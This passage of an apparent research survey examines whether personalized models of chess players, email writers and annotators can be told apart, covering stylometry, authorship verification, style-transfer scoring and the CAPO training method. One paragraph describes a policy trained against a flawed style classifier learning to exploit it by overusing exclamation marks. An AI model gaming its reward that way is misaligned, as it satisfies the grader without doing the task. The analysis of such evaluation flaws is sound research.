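A lead of 5 percentage points can be enough to pick one person out of 400, given enough moves. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of moves and every wrong one predicts 50%. In a single game of 30 moves, the right model averages 16.5 correct predictions and the others average 15, a difference that luck can easily hide. Over 3,000 moves, or about 100 games, the averages are 1,650 and 1,500, while luck typically shifts a model's total by only about 27. If the models' successes were independent, the right one would outscore all 399 others about 99% of the time.

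McIlroy-Young and colleagues also prove a more cautious guarantee. With n models, the right one comes first with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of moves exceeds

(24/ε²)·(ln n + ln(1/δ))

where ε is the right model's relative advantage, here 0.1. For 400 players and a 90% chance of success, this comes to just under 20,000 moves. In practice they needed far fewer.

| Games used | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
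|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

The bottom right figure compares with 95% for the vector system when identifying the same 400 players from the same stage of the game. So the personal models missed much of what makes these players distinctive, even though each was trained on thousands of its player's games.

### Skill, habits and blunders

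The evidence suggests that these systems don't mostly sort players by strength. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues restricted the vector system's test to players rated close to 1900, a good amateur level, it still identified 92.6% of them. A classifier given only how much each move weakened the player's position identified at most 1.4% of the 400 players with personal models.

More recent work has tried to separate style from strength by design. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds 32 numbers for each player to a model that already takes ratings into account. Those numbers explained only 12% to 16% of the variation in ratings, so they mostly describe something other than strength. They improved the model's predictions only slightly, as measured by the probability it gave to the moves people played. The gain was 0.41% for players rated above 2500 and 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250, at whose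 level more ways of playing a position seem reasonable.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated their identification test using only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. That is only two or three more players out of 400, which is thin evidence for their suggestion that mistakes are the most revealing moves. Their definition is also broad, covering about 35% of all moves, and many of those must be everyday inaccuracies. The test does show that blunders alone are enough to identify players. Since the size of a player's mistakes is almost no help in identifying them, the useful information must lie in which mistakes they make and in what positions.

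Chess players tend to think of style as taste. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, surveyed 50 players and experts, and 80% agreed that professionals can be recognised by their moves. Asked what makes a player recognisable, 88% chose a leaning towards attack or defence, 68% chose attitude to risk and 60% chose openings. But they largely agreed on the dominant style of only four of ten leading grandmasters (holders of chess's highest title). The survey didn't ask anyone to identify a player from a game, so it doesn't show how well people can do this.

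### Whether the models' own games are recognisable

All the accuracies so far are for games that people played, but a discrimination test needs games that the models played. Researchers have only recently begun to run such tests.

Most of the progress in 2025 was in scale. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate copies of Maia with one shared network and a vector of 256 numbers for each player, which controls how the network plays. Given 100 games, the network picked the right player out of 47,864 in 94.4% of cases. The paper compares this with older results for whole games, so the openings probably helped here too. The network can also generate moves, but the paper tested identification only on people's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) cut the data needed for a personal model to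 20 games by starting from the model of a similar player. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the gain that had previously taken 5,000 games.

Frisoni and colleagues tested generated games by training ten small language models, each on the moves of one grandmaster, and having them play against the chess engine Stockfish. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 real games by each grandmaster. The right grandmaster was among the classifier's top five guesses for 80% of real games and 72% of generated ones, where random guessing would give 50%. The classifier therefore beat chance by 22 percentage points on generated games, compared with 30 on real ones.

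Placing the right player in the top five of ten is a very lenient test. Frisoni and colleagues consider the classifier a failure because it couldn't reliably tell even the real grandmasters apart, and they left it out of their main analysis. The models were also only slightly personalized. On average, each predicted its own grandmaster's moves about 1.7 points better than the other nine models did.

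The best evidence so far comes from Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*. Hanna modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against people outside the group. Each pair of models then played 10,000 games. Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight players, which the models had not trained on.

Hanna tried all 40,320 ways to match eight models to eight names. Under one training method, the correct matching reproduced the real mix of openings better than any other. This is a strong result, because the models had never trained on a game between two of these players. But when Hanna compared wins, draws and losses instead, the correct matching ranked 8,096th, which is not much better than a random one would do. Under a second method, the correct matching ranked 143rd for results and 1,789th for openings. A tester who used only one of these measures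 could therefore have concluded that either method succeeded or failed, depending on the measure.

Even the best match was rough. The total variation distance between generated and real openings averaged 0.44 for the correct matching and 0.58 across all matchings. Some pairs had played only 25 real games, and Hanna estimates that small samples alone would produce a distance of about 0.32. Because the test pools 10,000 generated games per pair, it doesn't show that anyone could attribute a single game.

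Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, show how a style score can mislead. They modelled 16 past champions and measured how far each model's mix of moves was from its champion's, with 0 meaning identical. Letting the models search ahead reduced the average distance from 0.141 to 0.101, but the share of moves they predicted correctly fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that searching may simply have smoothed out the mix of moves. Even with search, the average model was as far from its own champion as the two most similar champions were from each other, whereas two batches of games by the same champion were never more than 0.069 apart. The study didn't check whether each model was closer to its own champion than to the other 15.

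### Imitating errors and serving aims

Suppose Ana tends to leave her queen undefended when she attacks, and a model trained on her games does the same. The model imitates her accurately, but it would serve her poorly if it took her place in a league match, because she has never wanted to lose her queen. Tang and colleagues say they are trying to learn a "flawed, human value function" from players who aren't experts. The blunder test rewards models for accurately imitating this kind of mistake.

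Mistakes are easier to tell apart from preferences in chess, because most players want to win and an engine can show which of their moves made that less likely. No engine can do the same for a delivery robot, where a wide detour could be a mistake or exactly what Ana wants. Even in chess, a player who enjoys wild attacks may happily accept worse odds for a more exciting game, and the engine will count that choice as an error.

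An accurate model of Ana's mistakes could still help her as a coach. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest looking for blunders that were more probable under a player's personal model than under the general one. The player is prone to these mistakes but others tend to avoid them, so she can probably learn to avoid them too.

Imitations may make fewer mistakes than the people they copy. *Otter* (2026) presents a model of human chess that accounts for the clock and earlier moves. The model predicts too few blunders, as do all earlier models of human play, according to the paper. In most positions the most common human move is sensible, even if people often make their own particular mistakes, so a policy that always plays the most likely move can play better than its source. Hanna also used Stockfish to make poor moves less likely in all the generated games, and the models' openings were still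 recognisable.

Omi and colleagues show that a designer can also make such changes on purpose. Shifting a weak player's vector towards a strong player's raised the win rate fairly steadily. They also made 2,000 players' models put more weight on a single feature, such as making good use of both bishops, with modest effects on the rest of the models' play. A designer might therefore be able to give Ana a model that attacks the way she likes to but keeps its queen. She would probably prefer it, but it could well score lower on a discrimination test than the model that blunders as she does.

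## Authorship analysis and text style transfer

Stylometry began with prose, so a tester can apply it directly to emails that a language model trained on Ana's preferences writes for her. Text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning, is also relevant because its researchers have long had to judge whether software has captured a style.

### Attribution and verification

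Authorship attribution means picking a text's author from a list of candidates. Authorship verification means checking whether two texts have the same author, or whether a particular person wrote a text. Both begin by turning texts into numbers.

The classic measure in authorship analysis is the rate of function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which people use whatever their subject. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts. When software had to choose which of two students wrote a text, it was right 81.5% of the time using 60 function words, and 88.1% using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

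Character sequences are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation, so they reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation all at once. Syntax features describe how someone builds sentences. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) test methods including LambdaG, which replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, then checks whether the remaining pattern fits the candidate's grammar better than other people's. Learned embeddings are vectors like those in the chess system, from a network trained to place texts by the same author close together. It can be hard to tell what these vectors represent.

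Burrows's Delta is a simple method based on common words. The analyst finds the mean and standard deviation of each word's rate among many writers, then expresses every rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Delta is the average size of the differences between the questioned text and a candidate on this scale, and the analyst attributes the text to the candidate with the smallest Delta. In this invented example, the rates are uses per 1,000 words, with the standardised values in brackets.

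| Word | Typical rate | Standard deviation | Ana | Ben | Unknown text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 10 | 60 (+1.0) | 45 (−0.5) | 48 (−0.2) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 35 (+1.0) | 28 (−0.4) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 (+1.5) | 4 (−0.5) | 8 (+1.5) |

The differences for Ana are 1.2, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.60. For Ben they are 0.3, 1.4 and 2.0, which average 1.23, so Ana is the closer match by Delta. Ben would have been the closer match on raw rates, where his differences add up to 14 against Ana's 15, because "the" is so common that it dominates the total. A real analysis would use many more words.

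Verification also needs a cut-off, below which a distance counts as a match. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) set one for a learned embedding called LUAR, using Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The best cut-off was 0.26, although it misclassified some pairs of each kind.

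### Topic mistaken for style

If Ana writes mostly about drains and Ben mostly about invoices, software could attribute their emails perfectly without detecting anything about how either of them writes. Function words don't fully solve this problem. Wang describes a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which topic affected the rates of four of ten common function words. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that seemed unaffected by topic, the software's accuracy at identifying the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, which is chance, while its accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%.

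Learned embeddings are especially prone to this problem, because ordinary training rewards anything that separates authors. Wang gives the example of a verification model trained on Reddit posts and scored by the probability that it would rate a random same-author pair as more alike than a random different-author pair. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere on the site, but only 0.58 when both posts came from the same conversation.

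*Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) describes a training method that discourages a network from relying on topic to identify authors. Each training example has three texts. Two are by the same person in different conversations, and the third is by someone else in the same conversation as the first. The network learns to give the first two similar embeddings, even though the first and third probably share a topic. Embeddings trained this way depended less on content than those trained without the control. They still captured surface markers, such as whether people typed curly or straight apostrophes in contractions, which may reflect someone's keyboard rather than their preferences.

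The control is also imperfect, because people return to their favourite subjects in different conversations. *StyleDistance* (2024) therefore trains on examples in which a language model has written the same content in different styles. Annotators present a similar problem, because their explanations repeat the content of the items they judge.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, show how much topic can inflate an imitation's score. They asked language models to write a new version of a real text from its summary, giving them either five samples of the author's other writing or none. They then used one tool to attribute the imitation to an author and another to assess whether it and the original had the same author. The results below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

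| Type of writing | Authors | Author in top five, real texts | Author in top five, imitations with samples | Author in top five, imitations without samples | Judged "same author", imitations without samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 95% | 92% | 88% | 94% |
| Emails | 150 | 80% | 60% | 29% | 86% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 90% | 36% | 19% | 53% |
| Blogs | 100 | 96% | 44% | 20% | 10% |

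The near-perfect results for news are misleading, since the model did almost as well without samples of the journalists' writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because journalists cover distinct topics. The samples added only 4 percentage points for news, compared with 31 for emails. The final column is even more misleading, since the verification tool accepted 86% of emails from a model given no information about the employee's style. The tool compared each imitation with the email that the summary came from, so the two shared content.

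### Closed lists, new genres and short texts

If Cleo wrote the unknown text in the Delta example, the method would still name Ana, because Cleo wasn't on the list. Open-set methods allow the answer "none of these", for instance when even the smallest distance is above a cut-off. Accuracy can also fall as the list gets longer. In one study that Wang cites, one method's accuracy fell from near 100% with two candidates to 46% with 10,000.

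Closed lists of candidates are especially awkward for imitations, because the actual writer is a language model that isn't on the list. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to sort reviews into seven groups, one for human reviewers and one for each of six models imitating them. The classifiers labelled about 87% of the reviews correctly and recognised more than 95% of the human ones. Many of the best clues were contractions such as "I've" and "don't", and several were listed twice, probably because curly and straight apostrophes counted as different characters. For most of the imitations, "none of these people" would have been an easy and correct answer. In a discrimination test, the list can reasonably be closed because the tester knows that one of the candidates trained each policy. But the observer's choice doesn't show that the policy closely resembles the chosen candidate.

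A change of genre can also make attribution less accurate. Wang describes an experiment in which 21 students wrote in six genres on six topics. Software trained on five of the topics attributed texts on the sixth with 94% accuracy, but accuracy was 82% when it trained on five genres and attributed texts in the sixth. Another experiment tested attribution on fan fiction set in fictional worlds that each writer's training texts didn't cover. Accuracy using three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%.

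If Ana's model is trained on her emails and then writes a speech, the human ceiling should be measured on speeches people wrote themselves, not on their emails.

Short texts are hard to attribute because most words rarely occur in them. In the Delta example, people's rates for "but" have a standard deviation of 2 uses per 1,000 words. If the word occurs at random, on average 5 times per 1,000 words, its rate in a 100-word email has a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone, more than three times the variation between people. The chance variation falls to 2.2 for 1,000 words and 0.7 for 10,000. Testers can pool many short emails, much as the chess researchers pooled games.

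### How researchers score style transfer

Ana might ask a language model to rewrite a colleague's email in her own style. Style transfer researchers would usually check whether the result has the target style, keeps the original meaning and reads fluently. According to *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview of the field, they mostly use a separately trained classifier to judge style, and often use overlap with the original text to measure how well the meaning is kept. They usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words in a text low probabilities. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) notes that perplexity can mislead when the style differs from the model's training data. For example, if Ana writes in clipped fragments, a good imitation of her may get a poor fluency score.

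Style accuracy was once the only automatic score, according to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), until researchers realised that a text could score highly while losing the original content. A high score doesn't even guarantee a realistic style. Suppose a classifier separates Ana's emails from Ben's by counting exclamation marks, and computes

P(Ana) = σ(number of exclamation marks − 1)

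where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Ana usually uses two, which gives 73%. An imitation with six gets 99%, although Ana has never written such an email. The classifier has only learned which side of a line each person falls on, so moving further from the line always raises the score. Delta would penalise the same imitation because it measures the distance from Ana's usual rate.

If developers also use this classifier as the reward in training, the policy will learn to add exclamation marks. It will then score very well on the same classifier, because training has exploited the weakness that a grader ought to catch. Tien and colleagues' learned rewards had a similar fault. A grader that uses other features and other samples of Ana's writing is a better check, although it may still share some of the same weaknesses. The same concern applies to imitation methods that deliberately train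 a policy against a classifier.

A measure of meaning that counts shared words will penalise a formal email for becoming informal, even if it still makes the same request. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that such measures should allow for the change of style. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) points out that some attributes are partly content, so changing them changes what a text says. This is a serious limitation for a preference test, because Ana may care less about how her emails sound than about whether they turn down meetings, and a score that rewards keeping the original meaning would penalise a model for learning that.

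Researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate text style transfer. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) reviewed 89 papers and found 23 automatic measures of style and 35 of meaning. Only 14 of the style measures and 15 of the meaning measures had been validated. Twenty-one of the papers had no human evaluation.

### Imitating ordinary writers

People imitated each other's writing long before language models existed. In 2012, Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie, then sent emails in her name for almost three years, copying her frequent use of semicolons. Zeng and Nini recount that forensic linguists spotted the deception because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than she did, a difference that a simple count could have missed.

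Zeng and Nini gave the language model GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. Six authorship verification methods mostly rejected the results as that person's writing, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a one-sentence request.

Some of the methods even rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for the imitations. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary and repeated itself less than the people it imitated, so Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may partly have been detecting machine-written text.

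If Ana's and Ben's policies start from the same language model, both will probably write with an unusually varied vocabulary. A verification tool could then reject both as impostors even if observers can easily tell them apart. An attribution test between the two policies avoids this problem because the traits they share don't favour either answer.

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026. Each model received three reviews by an Amazon reviewer and had to write one in the same style about a different kind of product. The study used the 100 reviewers with the most consistent writing, which should have made the task easier. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations fell within the cut-off 32.5% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the other five models.

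Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews had 743 exact sentence matches with the samples, and still had 690 when the prompt forbade copying. The two halves of the reviewers' own writing had 58 such matches. One copied sentence was "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". Reusing people's stock phrases works well for matching their embedding, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what they would say about a new product.

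The models imitated reviewers more closely when the reviewers' own reviews were more alike. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini and weaker for the other models. Part of this correlation may come from the measure itself, because any text tends to be further on average from a varied set of samples than from a uniform one. Reviewers with unusual styles were neither easier nor harder to imitate.

Both studies used only prompts. Gupta and Ishihara cite other work in which more strategic attacks using open models passed verification up to 78% of the time, so the two studies don't show that language models in general are incapable of imitation.

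The result can also depend on the tool used. Wang and colleagues used several tools to score the same set of blog posts, which three models had written in imitation of particular authors. The verification tool accepted 19% of the imitations, and the attribution tool ranked the right author in its top five for 44%. A third measure used hand-picked features of vocabulary and grammar to check whether a text was closer to its author's usual style than to other people's. The imitations passed this check 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the authors' own posts. A tester who used only the third measure would have concluded that the imitation was complete, but GPTZero, a tool for detecting AI-written text, classified only 9% of the same posts as human-written.

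### One agent for each Enron employee

The studies so far tested whether a model could pass for a person. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, by Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues, compared models trained for different people, which is closer to a discrimination test. It used emails from employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence became public during the investigation into its collapse.

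The researchers trained a small model, called a preference agent, for each of five employees. A large language model first tried to write the employee's emails without any personal information about them. Comparing these drafts with the real emails produced rules describing what the employee does differently. The agent learned to write such rules for new emails, and the large model followed them. One agent, for example, learned that its user usually signs off as "Kay".

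Shashidhar and colleagues then ran all five agents on all five employees' emails. They used BERTScore to measure how close in meaning each generated email was to the one the employee had written. They report that the agents performed best on their own users' emails, and conclude that the agents had captured individual styles.

That conclusion depends on how one reads the five-by-five table of scores. If agents are the rows, each row shows whose emails an agent reproduces best, and each column shows which agent works best for a given employee. Going by columns, the agent trained on Benjamin Rogers scores higher than three other employees' own agents on those employees' emails. Someone who matched each employee with the highest-scoring agent would therefore get at most two of the five right.

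If the columns were the agents, the same numbers would mean that three agents did better on Rogers's emails than on their own users'. That would contradict the paper's statement that agents perform best for their own users, so the rows are more likely to be the agents. Perhaps the rules learned from Rogers were simply good advice for writing business emails.

General quality of this kind can hide a personal signal, but subtracting averages can reveal it. In the invented scores below, Ana's agent corresponds to Rogers's. The adjusted scores are in brackets.

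| | Ana's emails | Ben's emails | Cleo's emails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | 73 (+3) | 66 (−2) | 65 (−1) | 68 |
| Ben's agent | 58 (−1) | 62 (+5) | 51 (−4) | 57 |
| Cleo's agent | 55 (−2) | 52 (−3) | 58 (+5) | 55 |
| Average | 62 | 60 | 58 | 60 |

The adjustment is

adjusted score = score − row average − column average + overall average

The adjusted score for Ana's agent on Ben's emails is 66 − 68 − 60 + 60 = −2. Before the adjustment, Ana's agent has the highest score in every column, so picking the highest-scoring agent for each person gives the right answer only for Ana. After the adjustment, each person's own agent scores highest on their emails. Swapping the table's rows and columns wouldn't change the adjusted scores.

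Comparing every one-to-one matching of agents to people, as Hanna did with chess models, also cancels out general quality, because each matching uses every row and column exactly once. Here the correct matching scores 193 in total, and the next best scores 182. With five agents there are 120 matchings, so the correct one would come first by chance less than 1% of the time.

The adjusted scores help with attribution, but Ben would still get better emails from Ana's agent, at least as BERTScore measures them. Kay's agent could also earn a positive adjusted score just by getting her name right.

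## Language models trained on one annotator's judgments

Annotators often work through the same items, so they are easier to compare than people who write emails about different things. Chen and colleagues used two datasets of this kind, each with four annotators. In VariErr, the annotators decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In R2, they score pairs of questions from −5 to 5 by how close they are in meaning. In both datasets, they also explain each answer in their own words.

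The annotators have noticeable habits. One VariErr annotator writes long explanations that keep mentioning "the context" and "the statement", while another often writes only "Irrelevant". In R2, one annotator mainly considers whether two questions share a topic, and another considers whether they would have the same answer. These two annotators apply different standards, which is close to having different preferences. Writing "Irrelevant" might reflect a preference for brevity or only a wish to finish quickly.

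### Recognising the annotators themselves

Before training any policies, Chen and colleagues checked whether software could tell the real annotators apart. Because explanations repeat the content of their items, their embeddings mostly reflect the item. To reduce this effect, they made one embedding of the item and another of the annotator's response (the answer and explanation together), each with a length of 1. They then removed the part of the response that points in the item's direction:

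content-reduced response = response − (response · item) × item

The dot product, response · item, measures how closely the two embeddings align in direction. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with (1, 0) for the item, (0.8, 0.6) for Ana's response and (0.8, −0.6) for Ben's. Both responses point mostly in the item's direction. The subtraction leaves (0, 0.6) for Ana and (0, −0.6) for Ben, which point in opposite directions. The last step rescales each result to length 1.

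This reduces content but doesn't remove it completely, because a response can reflect its item in other ways. In VariErr, a linear model recovered 18% of the variation in the item embeddings from the ordinary response embeddings, but only 4.5% from the content-reduced ones.

Given one content-reduced VariErr annotation at a time, a classifier identified the right annotator 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers then averaged several annotations by the same person. Averaging keeps what the annotations have in common, such as frequent use of the word "context", while the peculiarities of individual items partly cancel out. If those peculiarities are independent, averaging 50 annotations shrinks them by a factor of about seven (√50).

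| Annotations averaged | VariErr, item and response embedded together | VariErr, content-reduced | R2, content-reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 92.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 83.9% | 96.4% | 100% |

The R2 annotators are easier to recognise partly because they use the scale so differently. One gave low scores to 59% of pairs, and another gave high scores to 79%.

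The 96.4% figure is less reliable than it looks because the test groups overlap too much to count as independent trials. The test used 160 groups of 50 annotations for each annotator, all drawn from only about 230, so an average annotation appeared in about 34 groups.

Another check, which doesn't rely on these groups, also supports the idea that annotators have lasting habits. Chen and colleagues measured 20 features of the explanations, such as length and the use of "might" or "could". In VariErr, the writer's identity accounted for 3.9% of the variation in each feature, on average. They then shuffled the names among each item's explanations 5,000 times, which kept the content the same but broke any link between a person's answers to different items. The shuffled names accounted for only 0.6%. In R2, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%.

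### What "preferred" means in the training

The researchers started from two small open models, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They trained a separate adapter for each annotator, which is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which each adapter learned to reproduce one annotator's 250 to 300 training annotations, including the explanations.

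Cross-annotator preference optimisation, or CAPO, then continues the training with DPO. The chosen response is the target annotator's annotation, and the rejected response is another annotator's for the same item. The researchers paired only annotations with the same label in VariErr, and only those with scores within one point of each other in R2, so the adapter had to learn mainly from the explanations. These restrictions left 425 pairs per annotator in VariErr and 369 in R2.

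DPO treats the chosen response as the one somebody preferred, but in CAPO it is the one the target annotator wrote. Suppose Ana and Ben give an item the same label. Ana explains, "The text doesn't say what the tickets cost," and Ben explains, "No info about price." CAPO makes Ana's policy more likely to produce her sentence and less likely to produce his. If Ana read both and liked Ben's better, an ordinary preference comparison would train the policy in the opposite direction.

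Chen and colleagues say openly that they treat Ben's answer as valid rather than wrong, and that they aim to match what an annotator did in the past rather than what would satisfy the annotator now. But this means CAPO trains for much the same thing that an attribution test measures. It rewards whatever separates Ana from the other annotators and gives no extra reward for what they all share, even if Ana cares more about that.

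### Single outputs and groups

The researchers compared CAPO with plain fine-tuning and several kinds of prompt. They scored attribution with an LLM judge and a group classifier. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched one output at a time to the annotators' own answers. The classifier, trained on the annotators' writing, took the average of 20 outputs as input and gave a probability for each annotator. Its "confidence" is the average probability it gave to the correct annotator. The table shows the results for Qwen3. Chance is about 25% in every column except the one for labels.

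| Method | VariErr labels correct | VariErr judge | VariErr group confidence | R2 judge | R2 group confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's number only | 47.2% | 23.7% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 24.8% |
| Written profile | 49.2% | 24.0% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 26.5% | 34.4% | 46.3% | 80.9% |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 28.2% | 49.4% | 51.0% | 94.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% | 84.5% | 51.2% | 92.9% |
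| CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 86.7% | 56.0% | 96.4% |

With Llama, CAPO reached 29.7% with the judge on VariErr and 53.0% on R2, and its group confidence was 92.4% and 98.5%.

The judge had 400 outputs to attribute for each method and dataset. If these are treated as independent, guessing would get 29% or more right about 4% of the time, so the judge's accuracy on CAPO's VariErr policies is above chance but not by much. Someone who read a single output from Ana's policy would have little idea whose policy produced it.

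Pooling explains only part of the gap between the judge and the group classifier. Suppose the judge picks the right annotator 32.8% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly. If it judged 20 outputs separately and we took its most frequent answer, it would be right just over half the time. The group classifier does better because it has also learned each annotator's habits from hundreds of annotations, while the judge sees only one answer by each person. A policy can write exactly like Ana but make a different point about a particular item, and then the judge may well pick someone else.

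The judge's task also has no human ceiling. Ana's own answer is among the options, so a judge asked to attribute it would only have to find the identical copy. To measure a ceiling, a tester would have to show the judge some of Ana's answers to other items instead.

Judging by the group classifier's confidence, the outputs of Llama's CAPO policies are about as recognisable as the real annotators' own annotations. When the researchers trained the classifier on the training annotations alone, it gave the annotators' VariErr test annotations 88.9% confidence and the policies' outputs 88.5%.

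They also tested whether the classifier was relying only on surface markers, by removing everything in the embeddings that a linear model could predict from the 20 measured features. The classifier still identified groups of real annotations 98% of the time on VariErr and every time on R2. But CAPO's advantage over fine-tuning shrank in some cases, especially on R2, so some of what CAPO adds is probably surface style.

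### More recognisable, less accurate

The researchers use group confidence to calculate the imitation score mentioned earlier, which runs from 0 (like other people's policies) to 1 (like the annotator). If C is the average probability that the classifier gives to Ana,

imitation score = [C(Ana's policy) − C(others' policies)] / [C(Ana) − C(others' policies)]

Suppose the classifier's probability for Ana is 0.95 on her own writing, 0.90 on her policy's output and 0.05 on the output of other people's policies. The score is (0.90 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 0.94. If the probability on her policy's output rises to 0.97, the score is 1.02, which means the policy exaggerates the traits that identify her.

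Exaggeration is hard to see on this scale because a probability can't exceed 1. The final classifier gave the real R2 annotators a probability of 0.99, so even a policy that greatly exaggerated their style would score only about 1.01. A score just under 1 therefore doesn't show that a policy has the right amount of Ana's style.

Another of the study's measures compares how often each of the 20 features takes each value in the policy's explanations and in the annotators' own, so it can detect overuse of a habit as well as underuse. For Llama on R2, CAPO raised the imitation score from 0.972 to 0.995 but increased the feature mismatch by 59%. In three other combinations of model and dataset, the mismatch changed much less, and with Qwen3 it decreased.

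CAPO's main results all have imitation scores below 1. The scores went above 1 only when the researchers relaxed the rules for pairing annotations, which let the adapters learn from larger differences in labels and scores.

| | Imitation score, strict pairs | Imitation score, any pairs | Correct answers, strict pairs | Correct answers, any pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, VariErr | 0.888 | 0.955 | 62.7% | 57.5% |
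| Llama, VariErr | 0.964 | 1.008 | 51.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3, R2 | 0.973 | 1.002 | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, R2 | 0.995 | 1.006 | 46.0% | 41.5% |

"Strict" pairs have the same label in VariErr and scores within one point of each other in R2. When any pairs were allowed, every policy became easier to recognise, but three of the four became worse at giving their annotator's answer. For Qwen3 on VariErr, the less accurate policies were also slightly easier for the LLM judge to attribute, at 34.3% against 32.8%.

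A policy can also agree with its annotators more often yet be harder to attribute to them. Chen and colleagues trained a single shared adapter on everyone's annotations, with a prompt that named the annotator to imitate. With Llama on VariErr, the shared adapter matched the annotators' labels 57.5% of the time, versus 51.2% for the separate fine-tuned adapters. But its group confidence was only 25.6%, near chance, versus 90.9% for the separate adapters. A tester who relied on attribution would have rejected the policy that agreed with the annotators more often. On R2, the shared adapter was worse on both measures.

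Given a profile and 50 examples, a much larger version of Qwen3 matched 65.5% of VariErr labels, more than any of the small trained models. However, the larger model's group confidence was only 54.2%.

Label accuracy is also a flawed measure of fidelity, because about 52% of VariErr annotations have the same label. A model that always gave that label would do roughly as well as Llama's separate adapters. Those adapters learned to write recognisably like four different people, but it isn't clear that they learned much about how those people choose labels.

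### Checkpoints, judges and human raters

Checkpoints are copies of an adapter saved during training. For CAPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint whose outputs a group classifier most confidently attributed to the right annotator. Group confidence was also one of their main results, so this selection could favour CAPO over fine-tuning, which had no such selection. As precautions, they trained the selecting classifier only on training annotations, applied it to outputs for a separate set of items, and used another classifier for the final scoring. But the two classifiers work in the same way and probably give high scores to similar outputs.

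They reply that the selected checkpoints also do well with the LLM judge, which was not used to select them. But the judge's scores are noisy. For Qwen3, the selected checkpoint and the last checkpoint have identical results on every measure except judge accuracy, so they are almost certainly the same checkpoint. Yet their judge accuracies are 56.0% and 53.0% on R2, and 32.8% and 32.0% on VariErr. Apparently, judging the same outputs again can change the result by three points. CAPO's lead over fine-tuning in the main results is between 1.5 and 4.8 points.

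A separate test supports CAPO more strongly. The judge saw 100 outputs for each combination of model, dataset and method, with the four options in four different orders. CAPO did at least as well as fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons. Its average lead for Llama on VariErr was 4.75 points, with a 95% interval from 2.25 to 7.5. So CAPO probably makes single outputs a little more recognisable.

The method of selecting checkpoints hardly affected the results. When the researchers instead chose checkpoints by ordinary training loss on the development items, group confidence on VariErr was slightly higher for both models, and on R2 it changed by less than half a point.

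Two people also rated explanations for 50 VariErr items. They judged whether each explanation made sense as the work of the annotator it imitated, given that annotator's real explanation, style and perspective. Each rater made 200 judgments per method.

| | CAPO | Fine-tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 91 accepted | 87 accepted | 54 accepted |
| Rater 2 | 92 accepted | 91 accepted | 90 accepted |

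Both raters ranked the methods in the same order, which Chen and colleagues present as support for CAPO. But CAPO beat fine-tuning by four decisions for one rater and one for the other. The raters also disagreed about whether prompting was much worse or almost as good. Both rejected more than half of CAPO's explanations, and neither had to say which annotator an explanation came from.

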